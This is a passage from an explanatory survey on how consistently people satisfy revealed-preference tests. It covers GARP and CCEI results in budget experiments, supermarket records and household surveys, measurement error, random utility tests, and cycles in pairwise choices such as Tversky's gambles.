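In James Andreoni and John Miller's giving experiment, described in the previous section, 91 percent of the 142 students satisfied GARP. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that people may have clearer preferences about sharing than about familiar snacks. But the test was also easier to pass, because it had only eight budgets and many participants always kept everything. In an experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight ordinary consumer goods and ten budgets, 24 of 42 students violated GARP.

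In 2007, Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv introduced a graphical task that let researchers collect many more choices quickly. Participants click a point on a budget line to choose how many tokens go into each of two accounts. Only one account pays out, selected at random with odds the participant knows. The first participants were 93 Berkeley undergraduates, who made 50 choices each. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, reanalysed the students' choices and found that 16 of the 93 passed the consistency test.

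For *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) gave the task to a representative panel of Dutch households, in which 1,182 people made 25 choices each. The mean CCEI was 0.881, and 45 percent of participants scored above 0.95. According to the draft, "of those, 22.8 percent have no violations". The share of all participants with no violations could therefore be about 10 percent or about 23 percent, depending on whether "those" refers to the people who scored above 0.95 or to everyone.

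*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) added a third account. In the 2025 working paper, 168 students at two Californian universities made 50 choices each, and 27 of the students passed.

| Task | Participants | Budgets | Pass GARP | Typical CCEI | Random choosers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 31 second-graders | 11 | 26% | mean 0.93 | 98% |
| Snacks | 42 sixth-graders | 11 | 62% | mean 0.96 | 98% |
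| Snacks | 55 undergraduates | 11 | 65% | mean 0.94 | 98% |
| Giving | 142 students | 8 | 91% | median 1 | 75% |
| Risk, two accounts | 93 students | 50 | 17% | median at least 0.95 | nearly 100% |
| Risk, two accounts | 1,182 Dutch adults | 25 | 10% or 23% | mean 0.881 | high |
| Risk, three accounts | 168 students | 50 | 16% | median 0.968 | high |

### Many choices, small violations

Pass rates are low in the longer experiments partly because there are more chances for a contradiction. Eight budgets give 28 pairs of choices to compare, 25 budgets give 300, and 50 give 1,225. In the three-account experiment, the median student contradicted themselves in only 4 of the 1,225 pairs, although not every pair could produce a contradiction.

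With three accounts, a student could have violated GARP without any two choices contradicting each other, like the shopper with three goods in the first section. But every student who violated GARP had at least one pair of contradictory choices. Dembo and colleagues conclude that these violations can't be explained by theories in which people compare options two at a time, consistently but without a single overall ranking.

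The number of cycles is a more dramatic but less useful measure. The median student had 7, but one in ten had more than 180,000, because even a few contradictory pairs of choices can be part of an enormous number of longer cycles.

The violations were also mild, with a median CCEI of 0.968.

How often people violate consistency depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 93 Berkeley students, 83 percent failed the exact test, 34 percent had a CCEI below 0.95, and 19 percent had one below 0.90. Even the 0.90 cut-off excluded random behaviour, since practically none of 25,000 simulated random choosers reached it. Polisson and colleagues consider 0.90 and 0.95 reasonable standards, and think anything below 0.90 may be too permissive.

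Most of the Dutch adults failed even at a threshold of 0.95. They scored lower than the students despite making fewer choices, and leaving out some of a person's choices can only raise the CCEI or keep it the same. Dembo and colleagues measured this effect with a stricter version of the index, described below. Its mean was 0.875 for all 50 choices and 0.908 for random halves of them. The real gap between the Dutch adults and the students is therefore probably larger than the difference in their scores.

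Choi and colleagues also simulated people who maximize a utility function with small random shocks. They concluded that for many of the Dutch participants, the violations were small enough to come from a "trembling hand". That doesn't hold for everyone, and many people could have substantial violations even with a mean consistency score of 0.881.

### When the test asks for more than some utility function

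In the risk experiments the options are amounts of money at known odds, so researchers can test for more than GARP does.

The bettor in the first section, who spent 2 on one heads bet when tails bets cost 1 each, passed GARP but violated *stochastic dominance*. One gamble dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning at least that much, and a better chance for some amounts. In the experiments with even odds, anyone who puts more tokens in the more expensive account also violates stochastic dominance.

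The bettor has a CCEI of 1 but scores 1/2 on a stricter version of the index, which measures how far budgets must shrink before the choices fit some utility function that respects dominance. The score is 1/2 because a single tails bet is the same gamble at half the price.

*Expected utility theory* is stricter still. It requires that the person always pick the affordable gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by the odds, according to a single utility function for money. Every budget line contains infinitely many gambles to compare with the chosen one, but Polisson and colleagues proved that checking a finite grid of gambles is enough. The grid contains every gamble whose possible payoffs are all either zero or amounts that appear in the person's choices.

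In one example, someone chooses (2,5), (6,1) and (4,3) from three budgets. The grid consists of the 49 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 6. The analyst looks for seven increasing numbers, *u*(0) to *u*(6), that make each choice at least as good as every affordable point on the grid, and better than any point that costs less than the full budget. The numbers 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 work. The theorem guarantees that some *u* defined for all amounts of money also fits the choices, so this person could be maximizing expected utility.

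The pass rate for real participants drops at each step. The two-account figures below combine the students who faced even odds with those who faced odds of one to two.

| What the choices must fit | Experiment | Exactly | At 0.95 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function (GARP) | Two accounts, 93 students | 17% | 66% | 81% |
| | Three accounts, 168 students | 16% | 63% | over 75% |
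| One that respects dominance | Two accounts | 4% | 53% | 68% |
| | Three accounts | 0% | 28% | just under 50% |
| Expected utility | Two accounts | 2% | 32% | 52% |
| | Three accounts | 0% | 16% | under 50% |

In the three-account experiment, requiring dominance lowered the students' consistency scores far more than then requiring expected utility did. For 85 percent of them, the shortfall from full consistency with dominance was larger than the further drop when expected utility was also required.

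This result is awkward for much of the theory of risky choice. In 1953 Maurice Allais described pairs of choices in which people tend to contradict expected utility. Theorists have mostly responded by relaxing one axiom, *independence*, under which mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of the two a person prefers. The best-known alternatives still assume a stable ranking that respects dominance, and those assumptions failed most in these data. Dembo and colleagues cite a related analysis of the same data by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, in which expected utility captured 85.1 percent of the predictable variation in choices and competing theories captured 85.2 percent.

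The third account matters for this conclusion because experiments with two accounts barely test expected utility once choices satisfy dominance. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who choose at random but never violate dominance. More than 80 percent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two accounts, compared with just over 20 percent with three.

The results may also depend on the even odds. About half of the Berkeley students faced accounts that paid out with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. At the 0.90 cut-off, 72 percent of them respected dominance but only 39 percent fit expected utility. Those who respected dominance but didn't fit expected utility all fit *rank-dependent utility*, a theory that lets people overweight or underweight probabilities. Under even odds, every student who respected dominance at that cut-off also fit expected utility. Dembo and colleagues found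 that, under uneven odds, departures from dominance were about as large as departures from independence, but not larger. So the case against the rival theories is strongest for even odds.

In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023) object to measuring distance from expected utility by shrinking budgets. They tilt the budget lines instead, because the theory restricts how people respond to relative prices. Their measure, *e*, is the smallest number such that the choices would fit expected utility with risk aversion if the person had misperceived each relative price by a factor of at most 1 + *e*.

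They applied it to 3,724 people in the Dutch panel and two American ones, who each made 25 choices at even odds. Only five people fit expected utility exactly. The median *e* in the Dutch panel was about 2.7, so to fit expected utility, half of its participants would have had to misperceive at least one relative price by a factor of 3.7 or more. Among people with a CCEI of 1, *e* varied as much as in the whole sample. Consistency with some utility function is therefore a poor guide to how close a person is to expected utility.

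The two approaches can also give different results for the same person. One participant in an American panel always put nearly equal amounts in the two accounts, but often slightly more in the more expensive one. Shrinking budgets gives this person a perfect score for expected utility, while *e* is large. Both results are correct, because the person lost almost no money but responded to prices in the wrong direction.

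Both approaches suggest that violations of dominance are a large part of the problem. On average, participants in the three panels put more tokens in the more expensive account in six to nine of their 25 choices. Echenique and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but never did this, and the simulated choices came closer to expected utility than the real ones.

Echenique and colleagues also ran a statistical test that allows for misperceived prices. It rejected expected utility for at most 30 percent of the Dutch participants and at most 11 and 21 percent of those in the two American panels, depending on how much misperception they allowed. Misperception on that scale could explain the other participants' choices, but the test doesn't show that they maximize expected utility.

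### Who is more consistent?

In the Dutch panel, Choi and colleagues found higher CCEI scores among younger, higher-income and better-educated people, and among men. The largest gap was 0.051, between young and old. The gaps were 0.033 between high and low incomes, 0.026 between high and low education, and 0.024 between men and women.

Choi and colleagues also found that consistency was related to wealth. When the person mainly responsible for a household's finances had a CCEI one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after adjusting for income and household structure. Adjusting for attitudes to risk as well barely changed the relationship. This is only a correlation, so consistent choosers may manage money better, or some other trait, such as patience with numbers, may help people with both the task and their savings.

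Distance from expected utility shows a similar but less uniform pattern. Younger people and people with jobs were closer to the theory in all three panels that Echenique and colleagues studied, and people who did better on cognitive tests were closer too. Education made a clear difference only in the Dutch panel, and sex did so only in one of the American panels.

Children seem to become more consistent mainly before the age of 11. In the snack experiment, sixth-graders had half as many violations as second-graders, and undergraduates had only slightly fewer than sixth-graders. Sixth-graders with better mathematics scores were somewhat more consistent, but only 37 scores were available, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Harbaugh and colleagues caution that a harder test might have shown more progress after 11.

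### Is a person's score stable?

Comparisons like these often treat consistency as a trait. If it is one, people who score high on one test should also score high on the next. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three new studies and five earlier datasets, including the Berkeley and Dutch ones.

They measured reliability by the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the standard they used, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and at least good above 0.75.

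In the main study, 148 people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend, in two rounds of 40 choices, with three screen layouts: a budget line to click on, a slider, and a list of options. The reliability of the CCEI from one round to the next was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the layout. Between layouts it was lower, about 0.4, even though the underlying decision was the same. About five months later, 97 of the participants repeated the budget-line version. Comparing all 80 choices from each occasion gave a reliability of 0.51.

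For the older datasets, Nitsch and colleagues compared one half of each person's choices with the other half. The reliability of the CCEI was 0.50 in the Dutch panel but only 0.26 among the Berkeley students. Halving a test usually makes it less reliable, so these figures may somewhat understate the reliability of the full test. But reliability was still only 0.51 in the five-month comparison, which used far more choices.

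Careless mistakes don't seem to be the main reason the scores are unreliable. When participants could revise ten choices from each round, neither their consistency nor the reliability of their scores improved. Nitsch and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people's scores differ too little. If nearly everyone scores close to 1, even small fluctuations can change how people rank. The researchers point out that such high scores are good news for economic theory, because they mean a utility function approximates most people's decisions well.

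Scores were more spread out in the Dutch panel, so its higher figure fits this explanation. The Houtman–Maks results do not fit, because that index was less reliable in the Dutch panel (0.16) than among the Berkeley students (0.44). How well a test separates people therefore depends on both the index and who takes it.

The differences between groups in the Dutch panel can still be real despite low reliability, because random fluctuations largely average out over hundreds of people and usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. But low reliability makes a single person's score a poor guide to how consistent that person will be next time. In these datasets, predicting people's second score from their first was about half as accurate as guessing that everyone would get the average.

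## How consistent are household purchases?

Most households violate GARP in their food shopping too, and their violations are again small. But a small violation is weaker evidence of consistency in a supermarket than in an experiment, because ordinary price changes give people little chance to violate GARP badly. In a study of 1,055 Chinese shoppers, the average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, but a statistical test could distinguish most of them from random choosers in the experiment and not in the supermarket.

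### Three sets of shopping records

Echenique and colleagues applied their money pump index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 of the households (80 percent) violated GARP. Half of the violators had at most two contradictory pairs of periods, out of a possible 325. The money pump index averaged about 6 percent of spending, or roughly $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213.

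Dean and Martin used the records of 977 Denver households, which logged the packaged food and drink they bought in any shop from February 1993 to February 1995. With purchases grouped by month into drinks, meals and snacks, 31 percent of the households passed the consistency test, compared with about 10 percent of simulated random choosers. In the 2011 version of their paper, the minimum cost index averaged 0.16 percent of spending, and the least consistent household scored 2.68 percent. Random choosers with the same budgets also scored low, averaging 0.45 percent. The average household was at least as consistent as 73 percent of its random counterparts, which Dean and Martin call only moderately better than chance.

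The Midwestern households do very badly on the same kind of comparison. When Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, only three or four in 494 violated GARP. So 99 percent of the simulated shoppers passed, compared with 20 percent of the real households, which gives a predictive success of about −0.79.

The random choosers pass so easily because they buy a little of everything. To violate GARP, a shopper has to favour relatively expensive goods in two different periods. Someone who spreads their spending at random over many products almost never does this, because they buy expensive and cheap ones in similar amounts. Real households are much more likely to do it because they buy only a few of the products on offer.

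The Denver data support this explanation. When Dean and Martin split the purchases into 38 categories instead of three, the random choosers' minimum cost index fell from 0.45 to 0.01 percent, while the households' index barely changed. In an average month, the households bought from only about eight of the 38 categories. Dean and Martin then built random choosers from real households' spending patterns, and the average household was again at least as consistent as 73 percent of them. The −0.79 is therefore due more to an unsuitable benchmark than to unusually erratic shoppers.

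| | Echenique and colleagues | Dean and Martin | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 494 households, American Midwest | 977 households, Denver | 1,055 customers, southern China |
| Periods | 26 four-week periods | 24 months | 24 months |
| Goods | Food brands | Drinks, meals, snacks | Meat, vegetables |
| Pass GARP | 20% | 31% | 15.5% |
| Mean CCEI | about 0.98 | about 0.99 | 0.946 |

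### The same people in a shop and in an experiment

Chen and colleagues used data from a chain of more than 400 supermarkets to identify customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020. They invited some of these customers to an experiment at a nearby branch. The 1,055 who took part each made 22 choices in the two-account risk task, at even odds.

In the experiment, 28.2 percent of people passed GARP, compared with 15.5 percent of the same people in the supermarket. The mean CCEI was similar in the two settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. However, a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. The rank correlation was −0.01, and it was no higher than 0.05 on the three other indices Chen and colleagues tried.

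The similar averages are misleading because a CCEI depends on how much prices vary. Suppose the rice-and-milk shopper chooses as inconsistently as possible by always spending all 12 on the more expensive good. At prices of 1 and 2, the shopper buys 6 litres of milk on Monday and 6 kilos of rice on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost 6 on the other day, so the CCEI is 0.5. If the prices were 1 and 1.1, the same habit would give a CCEI of 0.91.

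In Chen and colleagues' simulations, random choosers had a mean CCEI of 0.635 with the experiment's budgets and 0.847 with the supermarket's. On average, real participants were 84 percent of the way from random choice to full consistency in the experiment, and 65 percent in the supermarket.

The gap is wider on the permutation test described earlier, which compares each person's CCEI with the scores of their own choices after shuffling. At the 5 percent level, the test distinguished 77 percent of participants from random choosers in the experiment and 23 percent in the supermarket. At the 1 percent level, the shares were 68 and 5 percent. The number of choices can't explain the difference, since the supermarket records contained slightly more (24 against 22). People who passed the test in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass it in the supermarket.

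The test can miss real preferences, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of these people shop at random. A second experiment, with 302 other customers, suggests that messy supermarket data doesn't explain the whole gap. They completed the risk task, a task in which they shared money with a stranger, and one in which they spent 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes at realistic prices.

| Choices | Random choosers' mean CCEI | Real mean CCEI | Distinguishable from random (5% level) |
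|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, first experiment | 0.635 | 0.941 | 77% |
| Risk, second experiment | 0.635 | 0.943 | 86% |
| Sharing money | 0.572 | 0.927 | 79% |
| Ham and tomatoes | 0.773 | 0.950 | 44% |
| Meat and vegetables in the supermarket | 0.847 | 0.946 | 23% |

The ham-and-tomatoes task had the highest mean CCEI of the three tasks, but a much lower share of distinguishable people. Participants saw the exact prices and made every choice in one sitting, so storage and badly measured prices can't explain this. Either people care less about the balance between ham and tomatoes than about money, or realistic prices vary too little to reveal what they want, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

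### Is there a general ability to choose consistently?

In the second experiment, people who were more consistent in one task tended to be somewhat more consistent in the others. The rank correlation was 0.41 between the risk and sharing tasks, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food. Some of this may come from people repeating the same habits on screens that look similar. For example, 45 percent of those who tended to pick the middle options in the risk task also did so in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of everyone else.

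The correlations were weaker within the supermarket. Chen and colleagues compared how consistent 822 customers were in one pair of food categories, such as snacks and meat, with how consistent they were in another, such as vegetables and fruit. The three comparisons gave correlations of 0.17, 0.10 and −0.05. For 938 customers with four years of records, the correlations between consistency in two of the years and consistency in the other two ranged from 0.11 to 0.19.

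Unreliable scores can correlate only weakly with other measures, but noise alone probably doesn't explain the missing link between consistency in the supermarket and in the experiment. Two measures of a single trait should correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.27 if the supermarket score has a reliability of about 0.15 and the experimental score has one of 0.26 to 0.5, as Nitsch and colleagues found for similar tasks. With 1,055 people, a correlation that large would almost certainly have been visible. This rough calculation supports Chen and colleagues' view that consistency is several skills rather than one.

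The two scores also had different predictors. People who shopped on ten more days a month had a supermarket CCEI about 0.024 higher, perhaps because practice helps or because more trips make monthly averages less erratic. Shopping frequency had no clear relationship with the experimental scores. People who did better on a short reasoning test violated stochastic dominance less in the experiment but were no more consistent in the supermarket.

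Shoppers differ in some stable ways that the CCEI mostly doesn't capture. When Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, which also required people to buy more of both goods as their budgets grew, the correlations between shoppers' scores in different years rose to between 0.45 and 0.50. The correlation between shopping scores and experiment scores on this test stayed at −0.02.

### What creates and hides violations in shopping records

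Researchers who use shopping records have to construct the budgets that an experimenter would set. They usually treat spending on food, or on a few kinds of food, as a separate budget, which assumes that a household's preferences among these goods don't depend on what else it buys.

Researchers also partly construct the prices they use. Chen and colleagues calculated the price of meat for each person by dividing their monthly spending on it, at shelf prices, by the kilos they bought. A shopper who switches from pork to beef therefore appears to face a higher meat price, even if no shelf price has changed. When the researchers used only pork and leafy vegetables, or gave all shoppers the same prices, the correlation between results from the shop and the experiment remained close to zero. Dean and Martin assigned every household the same price for each category, because more than four-fifths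 of households lacked a complete price record of their own. A different formula for averaging those prices halved the measured cost of violations, from 0.16 to 0.08 percent of spending, but left the pass rate at 31 percent.

Storage can make a sensible shopper look inconsistent. For example, a shopper might buy mostly milk on Monday, when rice is cheap, and mostly rice on Tuesday, when rice is expensive, because they had a full sack of rice at home on Monday and ran out by Tuesday. Researchers add up purchases over a month to reduce this problem, but this can also hide contradictions. If the shopper repeats the same two purchases every month, the monthly totals never change, so the monthly record contains no contradiction.

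The pass rate fell from 31 percent to 1 percent when Dean and Martin used two-week periods, for a smaller sample of 397 households. Most of the drop probably came from having 48 choices instead of 24, because the average household still did at least as well as 69 percent of random choosers. Both pass rates depend on how the researcher divides up time, so neither can be treated as the true share of consistent households.

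Tastes may also change with the seasons. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured how far a person's CCEI fell when purchases from two seasons were combined, and compared this with the fall from combining two random halves of the same purchases. The CCEI fell by 0.012 when spring was combined with autumn, and by 0.009 with random halves. The differences were similarly small for spring and winter, meal times and other hours, and discounted and other purchases. Tastes therefore seem to shift with the setting, but these shifts explain little of the overall inconsistency.

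Echenique and colleagues looked for a seasonal effect in ice cream purchases and found none. Violations between summer and winter were, if anything, slightly less costly than those between winter and spring. They caution that shops often cut prices when demand peaks, which could hide a change in tastes. A household that buys more ice cream in summer, when it is cheaper, looks consistent even if its tastes have changed.

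Violations may also arise because several people shop for one household. Dean and Martin tested an extreme case by treating 30 employed single people under 40 as one shopper. Individually these people were about as consistent as everyone else, but their combined purchases had a minimum cost index of 12 percent of spending, worse than all 50 random simulations. Yet in Denver, households with a single head were less consistent than those with several heads. Relative to random choice, their violations were larger by 0.11 percent of spending. Smaller households also had more costly violations in the Midwestern data. These results don't rule out disagreement within couples, because people who live alone may differ in other ways, but disagreement can't be the main cause of violations in these records.

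### How much could be measurement error?

A coupon missing from the data can make consistent choices look like a violation. Suppose the rice-and-milk shopper had a coupon on Monday for 1.50 off each litre of milk. The recorded price is 2 a litre, but the shopper paid 0.50. Monday's basket of 2 kilos of rice and 5 litres of milk then cost 4.50, while Tuesday's basket of 5 kilos and 2 litres would have cost 6. The shopper could not have bought Tuesday's basket with the money they spent on Monday, so the contradiction disappears.

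In the Midwestern data, 86 percent of transactions took place at the shelf price, and most of the others involved coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as variable as the coupon discounts could account for violations as costly as those they observed. They couldn't rule this out for any violation. Even when they assumed errors one-fifth as large, they could rule it out for only about 5 percent of the violations. But the test is lenient by construction, so the results show only that errors could explain the violations.

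*Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) presents a more general test. It treats the true prices and quantities as unknown and checks whether some distribution of errors could turn choices that fit the theory into the recorded ones. The errors can take almost any form if they meet a condition on their average. For survey data, the condition is that people report their total spending correctly on average, even if they misreport particular items.

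Aguiar and Kashaev first used their test to check whether a panel of Spanish households followed *exponential discounting*, a theory stricter than GARP. A person who follows it discounts the future at a constant rate, so a plan that looks best today still looks best later. An older test that ignores measurement error rejects the theory for single-person households. Aguiar and Kashaev's test does not, though it still rejects the theory for couples. They suggest the couples' inconsistency comes from combining two people's preferences. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Denver result, because a couple could buy a consistent mix of foods each month and still disagree about how much to save.

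Their second application was to an experiment on risky choices in which most participants violated GARP. If participants misperceived prices, with errors that average to zero, the data don't reject utility maximization. If participants saw the prices correctly but made random slips when entering their choices, the data strongly reject it. The result depends on which kind of mistake people make, and we can't tell that from the choices alone. Both tests apply to a group as a whole, so failing to reject the theory doesn't mean that each member maximizes utility.

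### When each household appears only once

Many spending surveys interview different households each year, so they record only one choice per household, which isn't enough to tell whether that household is consistent. But the choices of the whole population can still form a pattern that no collection of consistent people could produce.

In the rice-and-milk example, a person violates GARP by buying both less than 4 kilos of rice on Monday and less than 4 litres of milk on Tuesday (ignoring choices exactly where the budget lines cross). Suppose one survey shows that 60 percent of people buy less than 4 kilos of rice on Monday, and another survey of the same population shows that 55 percent buy less than 4 litres of milk on Tuesday. These shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of people must do both and violate GARP. If everyone were consistent, the shares could add up to at most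 100 percent.

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, extended this reasoning to many budgets and goods. Their test checks a *random utility model*, in which each choice maximizes some utility function, but the function varies across the population. It works in three steps:

1. Cut each budget into patches wherever another budget crosses it. All choices within a patch reveal the same preferences, so only the share of people in each patch matters.
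2. List every way that a consistent person could pick one patch from each budget. Each way is a type of consumer.
3. Check whether some mixture of these types would produce the observed shares.

In symbols, the observed shares *π* must equal *Aν*, where each column of the matrix *A* describes one type and the vector *ν* gives the types' weights, none of which can be negative. The list of types can be very long, with 336,467 entries for one seven-year stretch of British data.

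Kitamura and Stoye tested whether British household spending from 1975 to 1999 was consistent, using overlapping periods of seven or eight years. The estimated shares of households making each choice usually didn't exactly fit any mixture of consistent types, but none of the departures was statistically significant. In one case, two shares that should have added up to at most 1 added up to 1.006. Small excesses like this are common when two years' budgets are almost the same, because nearly everyone makes the same choice in both years. The true shares then add up to just under 1, and a small sampling error can push the estimated total above 1.

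This result means the surveys are compatible with a population of consistent households whose tastes differ, but it doesn't show that the households are consistent. If 30 percent of people buy less than 4 kilos on Monday and 30 percent buy less than 4 litres on Tuesday, the population passes the test. It passes because these could be different people, none of whom contradict themselves, but they could also be the same people, who all do. A population of Bronars's random choosers would also pass, because only a third of the population falls in each group, even though one in nine choosers violates GARP. The test also assumes that the mix of tastes stays the same from year to year, apart from differences linked to total spending.

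A randomized experiment can make groups comparable, but it doesn't show what each person would have chosen in another group. In *Testing consumer theory*, Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017) studied a fundraising letter from the Bavarian State Opera that offered different recipients different schemes for topping up their donations. They used a statistical model to predict what each donor would have given under another scheme, and concluded that at least 80 percent of donors were consistent with GARP.

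However, the predictions are averages for people with similar characteristics, and individuals can differ widely from them. In one comparison, all 15 people who gave less than €20 counted as violators because the model predicted that they would have given about €62 on average under another scheme. None of the 15 was observed under that scheme. Adena and colleagues suspect that some apparent violations arose because the other scheme, which added €20 to any gift, attracted small donors who would otherwise have given nothing.

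## How often do pairwise and menu choices contradict each other?

Most preference-learning systems ask people to pick between two options. Without prices, the basic contradiction is a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In an experiment with closely matched gambles, about 11 percent of triples of answers formed cycles, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin flips. Estimates of how many people have genuinely cyclic preferences vary widely, from 1 in 18 to about 2 in 5 with similar gambles, mainly because researchers treat changing answers differently.

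### How many cycles would noise produce?

With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has two possible answers. Someone who flips a coin for each pair is equally likely to give any pattern of answers, and *n*! of these patterns match a ranking. The probability that random answers form a ranking is therefore

*n*! / 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

If someone chooses at random between every pair of items, the probability that their choices fit a single ranking is 75 percent for three items, 12 percent for five and about one in ten million for ten. A test with three items therefore has little power, while one with five detects 88 percent of random choosers.

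Now suppose a person really does rank A above B above C, but answers each question wrongly with probability *p*, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways. Either the person gets only A against C wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)², or they get the other two pairs wrong and A against C right, which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The sum is

*p*(1 − *p*).

If a person has a consistent ranking but makes errors in 15 percent of pairwise choices, about 13 percent of triples are cycles. With five items, this person gives a complete set of answers without any cycle only 41 percent of the time.

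An error rate of 15 percent is plausible but fairly high. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, estimated error rates for 47 of the Berkeley students who took the risk task described earlier. The middle half of the students had rates between 5 and 14.5 percent. These students chose from budgets, but the same error rates in pairwise choices would produce cycles in 5 to 12 percent of triples.

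The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If the person errs 20 percent of the time on the two close pairs and 5 percent of the time on A against C, the average error rate is still 15 percent, but only 7 percent of triples are cycles.

Answers that contain no cycle can still be wrong. If each choice has a 15 percent chance of error, about 30 percent of the cycle-free triples give the wrong ranking.

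### What transitivity means when answers vary

People often answer the same question differently when it comes up again, so researchers repeat each pair many times. Write P(A,B) for the probability that a person picks A over B. There are several ways to extend the idea of a consistent ranking to such probabilities:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A,C) is also at least 1/2.
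- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: under the same condition, P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).
- The *triangle inequality*: P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) is at most 1.

The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong condition, because the gaps between scores add up. If a person picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, the model predicts A over C about 84 percent of the time. Language models' choices often violate this condition. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models and found more violations than noise around a single ranking could explain.

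Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), use a story to show why the choice of transitivity condition matters. A student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, but she always picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. The cycle appears only when the student combines the days.

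Another adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these choices, although they look more sensible. If he followed some ranking on each occasion, he would have to rank the alumni centre above the library and the library above the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, so he would pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least that often.

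| Chooser | P(A,B), P(B,C), P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | fails | fails | passes |
| Second adviser | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | passes | fails | fails |
| Bradley–Terry chooser | 0.7, 0.7, 0.84 | passes | passes | passes |
| Coin flipper | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | passes | passes | passes |

For up to five options, some mixture of rankings can produce a given set of choice probabilities if and only if every triangle inequality holds. Testing these inequalities therefore tests a random utility model, like the one for household surveys in the previous section, but applied to one person's choices over time.

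Someone who chooses by flipping a coin passes all three tests. So does a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time and has the opposite preferences the other half, because each option in a pair is still chosen 50 percent of the time. Someone who alternates between two opposite rankings produces the same proportions, so a researcher can tell these three people apart only by looking at which answers occur together.

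### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles. He designed five gambles for his main experiment. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a 1/24 higher chance of winning, up to gamble *e*, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to overlook.

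Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when the probabilities were close and the better chance of winning otherwise. Someone who follows this rule prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *e*, but prefers *e* to *a*.

He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers suggested this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five. One participant chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e* at least 75 percent of the time in each pair, but chose *e* over *a* 85 percent of the time. Another described a way of choosing that matched Tversky's rule almost exactly. When asked whether it could lead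 to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The result depended on the gambles. Tversky gave the screening questions to 36 other students, and 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the differences in probability, and eight did when he reduced the differences in prize money.

In another experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again kept only the students who seemed to follow the rule, 15 this time, and adjusted the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold. He asked about each pair three times and took the majority answer. In these majority answers, 31 percent of triples formed cycles, more than the 25 percent expected from coin flips. Tversky estimated that people who satisfied weak stochastic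 transitivity would have produced about 20 percent.

These experiments show that a researcher can find people and options that produce many cycles, but they don't measure how common cycles are. Tversky said they were not meant to.

### One set of answers, several verdicts

Later researchers repeatedly re-examined the results from the main experiment's eight participants. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews much of this work and adds new tests.

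| Test applied to Tversky's eight participants | People who fail |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity, Tversky's test | 5 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, Iverson and Falmagne's 1985 correction | 1 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, newer test by Ranyard and colleagues | 3 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, Bayesian comparison | 6 |
| Triangle inequalities, Regenwetter and colleagues | 1 |
| Triangle inequalities, Bayesian comparison | 3 |

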